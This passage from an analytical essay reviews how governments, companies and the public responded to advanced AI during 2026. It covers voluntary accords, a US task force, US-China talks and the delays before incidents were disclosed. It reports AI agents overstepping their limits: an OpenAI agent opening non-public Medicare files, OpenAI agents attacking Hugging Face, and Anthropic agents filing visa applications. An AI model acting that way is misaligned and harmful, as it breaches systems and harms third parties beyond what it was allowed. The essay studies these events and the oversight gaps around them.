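Letting evaluators in hurts a company much less than slowing down. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so its leaders can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing. Events that autumn fit this explanation. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, shows that by 19 November, under ten weeks after the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models. Anthropic also first sold shares to the public that day, and activists had called a protest at the company for the same day. These events illustrate Jedlička's two blocs well, though both blocs are still far smaller and milder than the ones he imagines.

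The less demanding promise fared better. By early December, OpenAI had allowed outside evaluators in at least some form, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, and Amodei had published a second essay setting out what legislation should contain. Live Science reported that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and its concerns were about a model it had already built, which isn't quite what Jedlička means by anticipation.

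A mathematical claim set off the next round of warnings. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had worked with the company's Claude model and believed he had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. A few days later Zvi's *AI #196* treated it as settled and reported that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

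Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

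Only ten weeks earlier, Wang's boss had seen no need for a general slowdown. This somewhat supports Katja Grace's view that concern builds gradually, without a single alarm. Still, Wang's claim that his industry may soon build something a thousand times smarter than people also makes Meta sound important, and his call for the industry to change did not commit Meta to changing.

### What governments did

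*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord of 29 September as one page long. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, to set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, and to hire outside auditors. These promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

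The Biden administration had obtained similar promises, including outside testing, from seven companies in July 2023. Officials seem to have reused an existing approach, as with the education bills after Sputnik.

The Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to make recommendations, which are due in February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will study whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that Americans want to know the government is policing AI, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority. Democrats made a similar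 complaint, and Representative Lori Trahan wanted a strategy authorised by Congress.

The promises have since become slightly more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to appoint internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. Outsiders can see whether a company misses these deadlines, though nobody can fine it for doing so.

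The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, may have more effect. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents under powers that long predate modern AI.

Two executive orders of 29 September relate to Jedlička's mechanisms. One required the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an attempt to change how people interpret the technology. The firms in the Census Bureau's survey seem to have taken little notice. The other put an AI chatbot on a central website for government services. Lock-in usually begins when a technology becomes hard to remove, and the chatbot will be hard to remove if people come to depend on it and agencies cut their other ways of answering questions.

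The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims before a November summit in Shenzhen, including sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

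Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement included this. Around the time of the summit, Trump also repeated that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The two governments are therefore cooperating on accidents while competing on almost everything else. RAND's players had wanted a private channel to Beijing before a crisis. The governments have agreed to build one, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether either would use it to admit that its own system was out of control.

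### How long outsiders went without knowing

Two incidents in 2026 make it possible to measure an information gap in days.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra a week before the government found out, so Australian officials formed their first opinion of the new model without knowing that an earlier agent had opened the files.

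The gap was much shorter at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

Hugging Face noticed the damage itself and could announce it without anyone's permission, which probably explains much of the difference. The Australian government depended on someone else to tell it. The 84 days include both the time before OpenAI noticed and the time it then took for anyone to tell the government, but the total doesn't show how long each lasted. Shortening the first delay requires better monitoring by the company, while shortening the second requires a stronger duty to report. European data protection law requires organisations to notify the regulator of a serious breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

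For four days, people knew about the Hugging Face attack but not who was behind it, much like RAND's players in Robot Insurgency. If runaway AI agents attacked a hospital network or an air force, the most dangerous time might be before anyone identified the source, when a government could blame a rival.

In another case, MeriTalk reports, citing The New York Times, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The press reported this only in the autumn, and Clayton used the case to argue for mandatory reporting.

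Even the 84-day figure may understate how long outsiders take to learn of incidents at companies, because nobody can count incidents that are still secret. Suppose three incidents happen on the same day, and outsiders learn of them after 5, 84 and 400 days. Someone who checks after 100 days will find only the first two, with an average delay of about 45 days, while the average for all three is 163 days.

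### Which earlier predictions these events support

The events of 2026 fit the research on panic fairly well. Neither the AGI claims nor the Hugging Face attack sent crowds into the streets, and most of the alarm came from experts, employees and politicians, as it had after Sputnik. Officials still seemed keen to reassure people, saying in a 3 December statement quoted by CNA that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Around the same time, according to Zvi, the government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new kinds of encryption. Both statements may be accurate, but people will remember the reassurance if the threat turns out to be worse.

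The crisis exercises also predicted events well. Officials in RAND Europe's sessions had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, and the Australian government went 84 days without even that. Players also wanted to agree beforehand on what would count as a crisis. Governments still haven't agreed on this, though the American task force is considering rules for reporting incidents.

Jedlička's mechanisms are easy to find in these years, but finding them is a fairly weak test, because almost every new technology brings interpretation and political conflict. His stronger claim concerns a break large enough to redirect AI, and none had occurred by early December 2026. Governments had new committees, channels and promises, and companies kept releasing more capable models. The largest changes of plan, such as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, followed problems with models that already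 existed.

The colonial cases suggested that a serious backlash comes late, often years after contact, and targets leaders who made terms with the newcomer. It is much too early to check this. Ansari's call for a ban was stronger than most of what politicians had said in September, but two months of stronger language does not amount to a revolt.

### Small steps and large ones

People's calm about ChatGPT and Astra may not predict calm about AGI, for a reason that the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Jedlička cites, showed in 1978. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, each person will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. That number is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up protesting.

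If the resident who needed 1 other protester needed 2 instead, the first protester would go out, nobody would follow, and the town would look quiet. An opinion poll would find practically the same attitudes in both towns. So a small protest outside an AI company is consistent with either very little anger or a great deal of it, and a slightly larger provocation could produce a much larger crowd.

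People could also ignore or reverse each of the things they have reacted to so far. Schools could unblock ChatGPT, investors could buy back their Nvidia shares, and OpenAI could withhold a model. If a system did whole jobs more cheaply than humans, many people would have no such choice. Critics could also reasonably reply to Brockman and Huang that Astra wasn't AGI. If most experts agreed that some later system was AGI, critics could no longer give that reply, and governments that had put off a decision would have to make one.

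The difference could also go the other way. Ten years of impressive releases might leave people so used to claims about AGI that they react little to a true one. They might also depend on AI by then for their work, medical advice and some of their companionship, and have more to lose from switching it off than anyone had in 2022. Unlike Moctezuma and Atahualpa, officials could also have some practice before a large incident, if the auditors, reporting rules and channel to Beijing prove useful in small ones.
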